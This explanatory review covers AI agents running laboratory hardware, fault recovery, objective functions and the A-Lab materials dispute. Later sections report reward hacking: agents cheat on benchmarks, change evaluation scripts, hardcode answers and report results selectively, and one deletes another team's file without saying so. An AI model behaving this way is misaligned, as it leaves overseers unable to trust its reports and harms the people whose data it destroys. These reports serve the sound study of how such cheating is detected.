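In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, released a preview of a shared way for AI agents to operate such machines. The *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a standard driver with a few simple commands, such as "read" (to get the temperature, for example) and "write" (to set it). The drivers list all devices in the same format, so agents and other devices can find them on the network.

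The driver also holds notes in ordinary language, called tags. A user can write down facts that the device's code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robotic arm, or let an agent ask for them in an interview. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent that has never used the device can start from this file. It can then send commands one at a time or write a program that runs the device without further reasoning from the agent.

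Tags can hold only what someone can put into words, so they miss some of a laboratory's tacit knowledge. Users may share more of this knowledge in an interview than on a blank form, but they still have to be aware of it.

Anthropic says that connecting a laboratory's hardware typically takes weeks or months, and that the standard cuts this to hours or minutes. Early results are closer to hours than minutes. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, describes a trial at Carnegie Mellon University with a robotic arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader. The arm read commands from files in a folder, the liquid handler accepted only an old type of Windows script, and the plate reader could be operated only through on-screen controls. Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, while a supplier usually needs several weeks.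 A PhD student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in less than a week.

The "minutes" figure comes from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, where the standard originated. One microscope there had relied on seven programs from different suppliers, which staff had to start in a fixed order. Adding a camera used to take days and now takes minutes. Time savings should be largest in a case like this, where the other devices already share a format. If every pair of devices needs its own translator, seven devices need 21 translators and an eighth adds seven more, whereas with a common standard the eighth adds only one driver.

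These figures come from early partners, and Carnegie Mellon's compares a measured time with a typical one, not with a second attempt on the same machines. Anthropic says the standard doesn't yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, although the Carnegie Mellon team evidently found a workaround for its plate reader. The company is working with manufacturers to add interfaces, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*.

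### SiLA 2 and UniLabOS

Laboratories already had a common standard, SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation), which dates from 2018. It describes each instrument as a set of features, such as heating or shaking, in a format that other programs can read. In noze's view, the main difference is that Anthropic designed its device descriptions for language models and included physical constraints and safety limits. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since a language model can also read a SiLA 2 description.

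Carnegie Mellon's machines still had three incompatible interfaces eight years after SiLA 2 appeared, so a good specification doesn't help much if manufacturers don't adopt it. Anthropic's approach may depend less on manufacturers, because users can write the missing drivers themselves with an agent's help. But when noze checked on 29 August, Anthropic had not published the specification, its licence or a compliance test for drivers.

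UniLabOS also provides common drivers and tracks both samples and devices. It treats a pump as something that acts, a vial as something that holds material, and a heated stirrer as both. One map records what contains what, from the room down to the sample, and another records which locations are linked by tubes or robotic arms. A laboratory can then run the same chemical recipe on a different arrangement of equipment by updating the connections.

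Before a workflow moves a crucible, UniLabOS checks that the route exists and is free. It updates the crucible's recorded position only after the machines confirm the move and, if the laboratory has a suitable sensor or camera, that device confirms it too. If a check fails, the software restores the old record and reports an error. Without a sensor or camera, the record depends on the machine's own report, which can be wrong because a gripper can close correctly without picking anything up.

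In one test, the developers disconnected the computer that ran a battery-assembly station. The scheduler paused that station's tasks, kept a separate mixing station working, and reconciled the records after the computer reconnected. The test didn't involve a physical fault, such as a spill, and *UniLabOS* leaves automatic recovery from physical faults to future work.

A common language for commands doesn't guarantee the same result on every machine. noze describes software from Tetsuwan Scientific that lets a protocol specify 15,000 revolutions per minute without naming a centrifuge. The software finds a compatible centrifuge and converts the request into that machine's settings. At that speed, a rotor with a 10-centimetre radius exerts 43 per cent more force on a sample than one with a 7-centimetre radius, so a conversion that preserved only the speed would change the experiment.

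### Fitting a recipe to one reactor

Chemical vapour deposition grows thin films by letting hot gases react on a surface, and the temperatures, gas flows and timing that work in one reactor may fail in another. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), of Google, used the model Gemini 3 Deep Think to fit recipes to a particular laboratory's constraints. This took minutes, and the laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors, including molybdenum disulphide, on the first attempt.

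The Japanese site TechFeed reports that developing such a recipe used to take days, and that people still loaded the samples by hand. The quick recipes gave smaller and less uniform crystals than optimised ones, and Schmidgall said it was unknown whether they would work in other laboratories. Getting all three right on the first attempt is impressive, but chemists have published many recipes for these materials, so the model could start from methods that already worked elsewhere.

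The team also tried a safer way to make MXenes, layered materials that chemists usually produce by etching with toxic chemicals. An extended version of Co-Scientist, Google's group of agents that generate hypotheses, designed the route for a semi-automated reactor. TechFeed says this took 25 rounds of human feedback and that people led the materials work. The reactor produced a layered material with structural similarities to the target, but Schmidgall and colleagues say more experiments are needed to confirm its atomic structure.

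*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* documents the division of labour more closely. In this 2026 paper, an agent writes recipes for a machine that builds mirrors from alternating thin layers. People supplied the calibration constants and set the standard of success before any of the agent's recipes ran. The thickness of the repeating unit had to be within 3 per cent of what a human-written recipe gave. The paper's supplement lists who made each decision at the machine. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* asks researchers for a similar record of which sample handovers they have automated. It notes that in chemistry, people still prepare the stock solutions and isolate the products.

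### Battery chemistry without air

Robertson and colleagues had far more trouble with their samples than with their interfaces. They wanted to find solvents for flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. The charge-carrying molecules have to survive in the solvent for a long time, and oxygen destroys most of them. Each test therefore has to keep air out for days or weeks, and the best solvents take the longest to test because the molecules decay so slowly in them. The group tried four ways to track the decay.

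| Method | Capacity | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects the charged molecules | 15 combinations in four months | People had to fill and seal the tubes by hand |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance, which tracks the products | About ten samples at once | Overlapping signals needed too much human interpretation |
| Gas chromatography, which separates the products | One sample every 15 minutes | The sampling needle pierced the seal and let air in |
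| Plate readers, which measure the fading colour | 768 samples a week | Air leaks, dissolving plates and dew |

The plate readers gave less chemical detail, but they could measure hundreds of samples in parallel. The group first had to put the readers in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with nitrogen, because air seeped through the film covering the plates. Manufacturers make most plates for water-based biology, and some battery solvents attacked the plastic. One turned a polystyrene well black almost immediately.

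Dew then formed under the seals and distorted the readings. The group switched to less volatile solvents and differently shaped wells, shook the plates between readings, and developed a way to correct the data. Once, the pipetting robot was slightly out of line with the narrow wells and picked up the whole plate when it went to fetch more liquid.

Supplies then became the limit. The study involved about 150 chemicals, which people had to degas by hand. The group had to buy more than half of them, often from small suppliers. Learned selection gave an acceleration factor of only 2 to 3 over random selection, and this fell as the untested solvents ran out. Robertson and colleagues stopped while they were still finding promising solvents, because each new one took too much effort.

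A universal driver would have solved almost none of these problems. The group overcame most of them, which fits King's view that the remaining obstacles are engineering. But the group's fixes suit particular solvents, plates and molecules, and a laboratory working with molten metal or living tissue would need different ones. Robertson and colleagues also warn that faster machines can create more low-skilled work for people, such as restocking, cleaning and disposing of waste.

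### Fifty steps in a row

Even well-adapted equipment fails occasionally, and a long procedure gives it many chances to do so. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ. For 50 steps at 99 per cent each,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so about 61 per cent of runs finish without a fault. A laboratory that starts ten such runs in an evening should expect about four to fail. For 95 per cent of runs to succeed, each step would have to work about 99.9 per cent of the time.

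In practice, faults often cluster, because one misaligned robot can spoil every step it performs. At the same average fault rate, clustering leaves more runs free of faults but causes more faults on the nights when something goes wrong.

At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container of raw material stops the work. Sisson reports that the robots can't always recover by themselves, so a graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, even at night, and can log in remotely, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. Cleaning up a spill presumably has to wait until someone comes in.

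Automatic recovery could save many of these runs. If software fixed nine out of ten faults, the failure rate in the example would fall from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent, and 95 per cent of runs would succeed instead of 61 per cent.

### An agent learns to fix a laser

The most detailed evidence that an AI agent can build this kind of recovery comes from QuEra, which makes quantum computers from atoms controlled by lasers. Electronic feedback holds, or "locks", each laser at a precise frequency. Vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock, and an expert then needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), a team of specialists had spent two to three weeks on a recovery script that could handle only the failures they had thought of. noze reports that the script worked 58 per cent of the time.

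QuEra then gave Claude control of a test laser through the Model Hardware Standard. Claude proposed a recovery procedure, tried it on the laser, read the instruments and revised the procedure. After hundreds of cycles, it had written a program that runs without AI. The program uses the instrument readings to identify the type of disturbance, corrects for it and checks the result.

Testers disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each. The program restored the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3 per cent, and the hardest cases took about 14 seconds. The five failures shared one cause in the equipment, and the program did not falsely report success in any of them. The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency on its own 43 times during the pilot, and the program corrected it every time. Nobody selected those 43 faults, so they are better evidence about ordinary use, but 43 successes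 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The agent also tuned the feedback so that the lock broke less often. The laser then stayed locked throughout a test of about 19 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost the lock about 30 times.

People set the scope, reviewed the work and decided what counted as proof. QuEra says its laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from spending effort on things that looked right but weren't. noze adds that the agent couldn't diagnose hardware faults, and that some experiments sat paused all night because the agent was waiting for permission to do something slightly risky.

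Lasers are convenient to practise on because an agent can attempt hundreds of recoveries without using up material, but retrying with a physical sample can make the fault worse. When the biotechnology company Genentech used the standard to measure protein, bubbles caused errors in the liquid handler. Claude treated the errors as software faults and tried again in the same well, which made more foam. It handled the problem properly only after experts told it to move to a clean well and mix less, according to noze.

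Simple checks can catch some faults before they do damage. The Carnegie Mellon team deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, says it has demonstrated recovery without human help when someone leaves a container in the wrong slot. In its system, Claude diagnoses the mistake and proposes a fix, which Automata's software assesses.

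### Faults that nobody notices

A silent fault is worse than a jammed rack that stops the run, because the run finishes with corrupted data. For example, QuEra's laser can settle at a wrong frequency and still appear locked, so the recovery program checks it against an independent wavelength reference before reporting success.

Suppose that, in the 50-step example, 0.8 per cent of steps have a fault that stops the run and 0.2 per cent have a silent one. Then 0.992⁵⁰, or 67 per cent, of runs finish, and 1 − (0.99/0.992)⁵⁰, or about 10 per cent, of those contain at least one silent fault. If the laboratory adds perfect recovery from every fault that stops a run, all the runs finish, about 50 per cent more than before, but 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, still about 10 per cent, contain a silent fault.

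A laboratory needs a second measurement or a sample whose result it can predict to catch silent faults. People cause such faults too. When a specialist tuned QuEra's laser by hand, the settings left extra noise near 220 kilohertz that the usual instruments didn't show. The company found it with an instrument not used in the tuning.

Robertson and colleagues found the leak in their sealed plates using control samples in the solvent acetonitrile. The colour faded from the top of the liquid downwards, which showed that air was coming through the film. A plate reader normally measures light through the full depth of a well and returns a single value, so the leak would have looked like an unstable molecule from that value alone.

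## Telling a machine which results are worth having

Even if a laboratory's machines never failed, someone would still have to turn a scientific aim, such as finding a better antibiotic, into an objective function. Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues (2024), in *The future of self-driving laboratories*, call the design of this function crucial. They also point out that the target may be a better material or a better understanding of the physics, and that a function written for one is little use for the other.

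### From an aim to a formula

A good antibiotic kills bacteria without harming the patient, reaches the infection and is cheap enough to manufacture. No laboratory can measure all of that for every candidate. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, searched for new antibiotics with software that scored molecules on properties a computer can estimate, including activity against *E. coli*, toxicity to human cells, difference from known antibiotics and ease of synthesis.

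The list captures only part of the aim. It leaves out how quickly bacteria would become resistant, for example, and each prediction has its own errors. The ranking also depends on how the formula combines the scores. A molecule that scores 0.9 for activity and 0.1 for safety has the same average as one that scores 0.5 for both, but if the formula multiplies the scores, the balanced molecule ranks higher, with 0.25 against 0.09. Du and colleagues multiplied the scores for antibiotics so that a molecule couldn't rank highly while doing badly on one of the goals.

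### What the weight decides

Suppose a chemist wants a reaction with a high yield and a low cost, and scores each option like this:

score = w × yield − (1 − w) × cost/100

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much yield matters relative to cost.

| Option | Yield | Cost | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.7 | 40 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

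With the same data, option B scores higher when w is 0.7 and option A scores higher when w is 0.8. Under this formula, a percentage point of yield is worth w/(1 − w) units of cost. Option A gives 20 more points of yield for 60 more units of cost, or 3 units per point, so the two options tie when w is 0.75.

More experiments could show that A's yield is really 0.91, but no experiment can determine w. A manufacturer could calculate w from the price of the product, but only after deciding to maximise profit. A laboratory that cared more about reducing toxic waste would need a different formula.

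The chemist also chooses the divisor. If the chemist divides cost by 200 instead of 100, A wins at w = 0.7, by 0.48 to 0.43. A weight can therefore be interpreted only once someone has fixed the scales of the quantities being compared.

Du and colleagues encountered this problem when their software designed chemical plants for separating water from an alcohol. The designs were sensitive to the weights on the different goals, and scores on individual goals varied more when people were less involved.

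### Pareto fronts

A laboratory can put off choosing a weight by looking for the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the chemist also finds option C, with a yield of 0.6 and a cost of 60, and option D, with a yield of 0.8 and a cost of 80. B beats C on both goals, so the chemist can discard C whatever the weight. A, B and D are all on the front.

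The front is useful because it shows what the chemist would give up for each gain in yield. But the chemist can usually scale up only one reaction, and the front gives no reason to prefer any one of A, B and D over the others.

It does reveal option D, which no weighting of the score would select. D costs 80, while the average of A and B has the same yield and costs 70, so D always scores below the average of their scores. Yet D is the right choice for a chemist who needs a yield of at least 0.75 at the lowest cost. The survey *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* lists such hard requirements as an alternative to weighted scores and Pareto searches. Setting the minimum also takes judgement, because a minimum yield of 0.85 would select A instead.

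Pareto fronts become less helpful as the number of goals grows, because more candidates end up on the front and someone still has to choose among them. Among 1,000 candidates whose scores on each goal are independent, about 7 are on the front with two goals and about 157 with five.

### When a search outgrows its proxy

A proxy measure is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Du and colleagues give several examples of software optimising a proxy too aggressively. When they rewarded the plant designer only for the purity of its product, it separated the liquids almost perfectly but added equipment that had no effect on the separation, because the score did not penalise useless equipment. A search for magnets without rare-earth elements found materials with strong predicted magnetism and low supply risk, but many would not have been stable. In the antibiotic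 search, a fixed set of goals produced molecules with high predicted activity that made poor drugs by other standards.

A simple example shows why a proxy can work in a modest search and fail in a large one. Each candidate's score is its real quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions of the same width. The scoring model also has a flaw that gives one candidate in 1,000 the top score, whatever its quality. The table shows the average real quality of the winner, in standard deviations above an ordinary candidate.

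| Candidates searched | Random errors only | Random errors and the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

If the scoring model makes only random errors, the top candidate's score exaggerates its quality, but a larger search still finds better candidates. If the model also has the flaw, results get worse beyond a certain search size, because the search becomes almost certain to find a candidate that scores well only because of the flaw. Someone who tested the scoring model on 100 candidates would probably have seen no problem.

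*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of AI systems that met an objective in ways its designers didn't intend. It recommends that researchers keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing, because most reward functions have loopholes. Laboratory tests help, since they show whether a molecule predicted to kill bacteria actually does. They help less if the laboratory can test only the top 28 candidates and all 28 ranked highly because of the same flaw in the prediction.

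Some proxies are close enough to the aim to stay useful even when optimised hard. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked AI agents to improve a model of electrical power grids. The score measured how badly the model's predictions violated the balance of power at each point in the grid. One agent, with extra instructions on how to do research, recognised that the score followed from Kirchhoff's laws of electric circuits. It built the training around those laws and cut the error by 91 per cent. A better score meant a solution that obeyed the physics more closely, so an agent could do little to improve the score without improving the model.

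### Novelty

Researchers who don't want to specify a target can reward a system for exploring. The simplest reward is novelty, the difference between a result and everything already known. But worthless results can also be novel. A mixture of leftover reagents is probably new, and a broken sensor that returns random numbers gives an unfamiliar result every time, so a system rewarded only for novelty would keep going back to that sensor.

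Novelty works better as one requirement among several. Du and colleagues wanted antibiotics unlike existing ones, because bacteria may already resist those. Their best candidate had a structural similarity of 0.28 to its nearest known antibiotic. On this scale, 1 means a match, and researchers often treat anything below 0.4 as new. The molecule was interesting because it also slowed bacterial growth. Whether something counts as new also depends on what it is compared with, which became a point of dispute over the A-Lab's "novel" materials.

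### Expected information gain

Another approach is to reward experiments for the uncertainty they should remove. If θ is the unknown quantity and y is the outcome of an experiment,

expected information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Unlike a crude novelty score, this formula gives no credit for a sensor known to return pure noise, because its readings reveal nothing about θ.

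Choosing experiments by how much information they gain can still favour trivial questions. If a drug has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, an experiment that settles whether it is safe gains 0.47 bits on average. An experiment that finds where a stirring magnet stopped, out of 1,024 equally likely positions, gains 10 bits, over 20 times as much, though nobody needs to know the answer.

The solution is to define θ as the safety of the drug and leave out the magnet, which means someone chooses the question first. Expected information gain is then an excellent way to choose experiments, because it favours those that best separate the remaining possibilities.

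### Surprise

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) tried to let software choose its own questions by looking for surprises. Their system receives a dataset without a research question. It prompts a language model to propose a hypothesis, such as a relationship between two variables, and then to judge several times whether the hypothesis is true. The system then analyses the data and repeats the judgement prompts with the results included.

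If the model answers "true" k times out of n before the analysis and k′ times out of n afterwards, its average belief moves

from (1 + k)/(2 + n) to (1 + k + k′)/(2 + 2n)

The system counts a surprise when this average reaches or crosses 0.5, or moves away from exactly 0.5. For example, if 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the analysis and 1 of 10 afterwards, the average falls from 0.75 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise. A search algorithm then explores the branches of related hypotheses that have produced the most surprises, and gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited.

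Across 21 datasets in fields such as biology and economics, this method found 5 to 29 per cent more results that surprised the model than other search methods did with the same budget. Agarwal and colleagues also had experts judge more than 500 hypotheses, and about two-thirds of the discoveries that surprised the model surprised the experts too. That is encouraging for a system without a research question, but all the experiments analysed existing data, and a surprising correlation may still be unimportant.

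The formula also registers surprises most easily on questions the model had little information about, while a scientist may care most about a result that overturns a firm belief. If the model's ten initial answers are evenly split, almost any clear result counts as a surprise, even on a trivial question, but if all ten are "true", the result counts only if all ten change.

Scoring hypotheses by surprise can also reward them for being wrong. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) examines AutoDiscovery's behaviour on data about storm names and deaths. In most cases, the evidence made the model less confident in the original hypothesis, and a rejected hypothesis could still rank highly. Rejecting a hypothesis is valuable if many scientists believe it, but may teach them nothing if the model has just invented it.

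Repetition is a further problem. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that AutoDiscovery overestimates its progress because it compares each result with the model's original beliefs. If the system discovers that a fertiliser increases wheat growth, it can score again for finding that the fertiliser makes wheat taller. The paper's remedy is to update the model's beliefs with earlier findings, filter out hypotheses that those findings already imply, and favour hypotheses unlike those already tested.

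### A language model's rating of interest

A system can also use a language model to rate how interesting a result is. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this because human scientists often disagree about what is interesting, which makes an automated rating hard to trust.

Zhong and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly treat a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. Researchers have used this schedule for years as a standard way to change the size of a model's training steps over time. An agent that rewarded itself for interesting ideas would have given itself credit for a routine adjustment. In the GPT-5 protein campaign, the best mixtures came from designs that the model playing principal investigator had scored both high and low, which is another reason to be cautious about such ratings.

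### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also exploit the test itself. The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking as a training problem in which models converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers now also use the term for similar behaviour after training.

The most recent comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result.

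In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent freed the space as asked, but no reasonable person would say it did the job well.

The differences between companies are large, but the individual rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1, and Faisal gives it a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

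Models that rarely cheat on standard tests may cheat more often when the instructions or surroundings change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. This matters for any laboratory where many agents share a notebook, because agents can learn how to take a shortcut from the record of its rejection.

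### From office tasks to laboratories

The evidence closest to laboratory science is a pilot study in which Zhong and colleagues gave an agent the papers, code and data for 12 scientific machine-learning tasks and asked it to improve the published scores. The agent gamed the evaluation in 5 of the 12 by reporting results only for a favourable part of the test data, using information from the test data to choose its model, changing the evaluation script, or writing the answers directly into its code. Zhong and colleagues don't assume bad intent, since many of the original projects had vague metrics or incomplete evaluation scripts.

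They then rebuilt the evaluation. People reproduced each published result and fixed the split between training and test data. The agent never saw the test data, a separate agent calculated the score, and a third looked for misconduct. The auditing agents flagged no runs in the main study of 20 benchmarks, and human reviewers agreed on the sample they checked. The auditors had also caught every known case of misconduct from the pilot. The agents improved on all 20 published results, so blocking these shortcuts didn't stop them from making progress.

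Some kinds of cheating are harder for an agent in a physical laboratory. It can't edit a plate reader's lamp, and a second instrument can check the first. But it may write the analysis code, decide which samples to exclude and choose when to stop repeating a measurement, which is enough to let it report results selectively. Claude came close to selective reporting in the dye testbed when it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures.

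Gray Swan's rates don't predict how often a laboratory agent would cheat, but they are a good reason not to let the same agent run the experiments and calculate the final score. A sealed test is harder to arrange in a laboratory than on a computer. Zhong and colleagues could hide existing data, but a laboratory has to set aside samples, pay for more measurements and keep the agent from learning the results.

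### Learning a goal from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to write a formula, and preference learning estimates the formula from those choices. In the yield and cost example, a chemist who prefers A to B must have a weight above 0.75. The next question could be whether the chemist would accept 140 more units of cost for the same 20 points of yield. A "yes" would put the weight above 0.875, and a "no" between 0.75 and 0.875. If the chemist is consistent, each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow the weight to within about a thousandth.

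Real people are less consistent, so the usual models treat each choice as a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Here u is the hidden value a person places on each option. People choose almost at random between options of nearly equal value and become more consistent as the difference grows. Software adjusts its estimates of u until they fit the recorded choices.

Learning a formula from a chemist's comparisons deals well with the problem of stating a weight, but the weight still comes from the chemist. The formula also can't capture a concern that the comparisons leave out, so if the chemist sees only yields and costs, it will ignore toxic waste. And the formula is another proxy, so a large search that optimises it can end up at options unlike any that the chemist compared.

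### Changing the goal during a search

Scientists often revise their goals after seeing early results, and Du and colleagues built their system, SAGA, to do the same. A person states the aim in ordinary language. One agent proposes measurable goals, another writes code to score them, an optimiser searches for good candidates, and a further agent checks the results for problems. The cycle then repeats with revised goals. People can comment on every cycle or let the system run on its own.

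SAGA proposed the kinds of correction that a good scientist would make. In the antibiotic search, it found that molecules with higher predicted activity tended to make worse drugs, and that many top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. It wrote a new score for stability in the body, which experts later confirmed was correct, and the next molecules were better. In the magnet search, it suggested replacing the supply-risk score with one that penalised rare-earth elements directly.

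The laboratory results are modest. Du and colleagues made 28 of the antibiotic candidates, and four cut bacterial growth by more than 80 per cent when combined with a compound that makes bacterial membranes leakier. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose, and it still needs to be made more potent. In a second project, 3 of 24 designed nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) attached to their target.

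SAGA's combined score separated the three successful nanobodies from the others better than any single score did, with a p-value of 0.03. This is suggestive, but three is a small sample. The laboratory tests covered only molecules designed with changing goals, so the evidence that changing goals work better than fixed ones comes from computer scores, which people had chosen.

Human comments often helped, but SAGA sometimes did about as well without them. When it designed DNA sequences to switch on genes in liver cells, the automatic version's designs were as specific as those made with human guidance, and more varied and stable. People still wrote the overall aim and decided what kind of object to search for. Du and colleagues note that SAGA couldn't start from "cure this disease" and work out whether to look for a small molecule or an antibody. It also depends on goals that a computer can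 score.

A system that can rewrite its own goals might choose easier ones, so it needs a test it can't change. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) has one agent write new proxy objectives for a mathematical search but keeps the evaluation schedule fixed. A laboratory could similarly let agents revise the screening score every round but judge the campaign by an experiment people chose at the start.

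### Saying what you mean

Language models let researchers state a goal in ordinary words, including conditions that are hard to put in a formula. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on cosmology, treats tasks with a numerical score differently from research whose goals are only partly specified. For scored tasks, its software searches through many versions of a program and keeps improving those that do well, but open-ended research has no score to guide such a search.

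Ordinary words can be ambiguous, though, as a chess experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows. Hoang told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on its ability to play chess against a strong program. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine and didn't mention this in its final answer. It won 19 games and drew one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five further attempts, Astra used no engine and lost every game.

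Five attempts are too few to show that the definition always works, but the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to dismiss. It suggests that some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions, which people can fix. The omission from the final answers is harder to excuse. A laboratory's request for "the best catalyst" could be ambiguous in the same way, since it might mean the most active, the cheapest or the longest-lasting. An agent that asks the chemist which one they mean would be more useful than one that picks a definition and spends a week optimising for it.

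### Predicting what experts would value

Another possibility is to train a model on experts' past judgements and use its predictions as the score. The model could rate more ideas than any committee could read. Disagreement between experts limits how well it can match any one of them. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.3, even a perfect model of their shared opinion would correlate with one expert's ratings at only about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. It could match the average of a large panel much more closely.

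That average may be what a funding agency wants, but it is a poor guide to ideas that experts initially reject, such as Shechtman's quasicrystals. Training on later success instead of first impressions would help, although success can take decades to become clear.

Zhong and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which an hourly checklist prompted the agent itself to consider whether an expert in the field would be interested in what it was trying. Together with instructions to read the literature, favour bold ideas and manage experiments better, the checklist raised Claude Opus's average improvement from 10.4 to 20.1 per cent, and that of Codex, OpenAI's agent, from 4.4 to 8.1 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of the other instructions. It does show that agents can do more than routine tuning when told to, though most of their gains still came from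 ordinary engineering.

### What a theorem statement settles

Mathematics avoids many of these problems once someone has written down a precise statement. A proof checker such as Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. No one has to weigh yield against cost, and searching through a million attempted proofs doesn't make the accepted one less reliable.

The formal statement can still differ from what the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. A careless translation of a conjecture could therefore be much easier to prove than the original, or unrelated to it. A statement with contradictory assumptions is even easier to prove, since any conclusion follows from them. An expert can often catch such mistakes by reading a few lines, which is far less work than checking a long proof or repeating a year of experiments.

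Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Lean will accept a proof that 7,341 is less than 7,342, and software could produce a billion theorems like it in an afternoon. When OpenAI ran its model on about 4,000 open problems, mathematicians had already done much of the selection by posing those problems and failing to solve them. They still have to decide which of the 722 resulting manuscripts to read first. King's concession that people are still better at recognising important questions applies here too.

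## Whether a measurement shows what the system takes it to show

A laboratory instrument returns a signal that a person or a program has to interpret, whereas a proof checker examines the proof itself. A loop with reliable robots and a sensible objective function can still go wrong at this step. The best-documented example is a dispute over whether the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, made the new materials its researchers announced.

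### The 2023 claim

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described a 17-day campaign in which software picked the robots' recipes and judged the results from X-ray patterns. Nature now carries a corrected version of the paper. The original claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a critique by chemists at Princeton and University College London.

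The A-Lab group took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated properties of compounds. The targets were predicted to be stable or nearly so, and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals with about 200,000 entries. For each target, software adapted up to five recipes from published syntheses of similar materials. If none gave a product that was more than half target by weight, another algorithm proposed further recipes. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about six per target, and stopped work on a target once the software classified a recipe as successful. The software's interpretation of an X-ray pattern therefore determined both what the laboratory did next and what counted as a discovery.

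### Powder X-ray diffraction

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, which you can picture as a stack of parallel layers. When X-rays hit the stack, each layer reflects a little of the beam. A wave that reflects off the second layer travels further than one that reflects off the first, by 2d sin θ, where d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The waves reinforce each other only if this extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ. This is Bragg's law:

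nλ = 2d sin θ

Most laboratory X-ray instruments use a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres. Layers 0.210 nanometres apart then produce a peak where sin θ = 0.154/0.420, which makes θ 21.5 degrees. Chemists plot peaks against 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns, so this one appears at 43 degrees.

A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so some lie at the angle needed for each peak, and one scan records all the peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Phase identification means working out from these peaks which crystalline compounds a sample contains, most simply by matching them against the patterns of known compounds. This is harder with mixtures, because the compounds' patterns add together and their peaks overlap.

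Rietveld refinement uses the whole curve. A chemist proposes one or more crystal structures, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts quantities such as the size of the repeating unit and the amount of each compound to bring the calculated curve close to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

R = √( Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w measured² )

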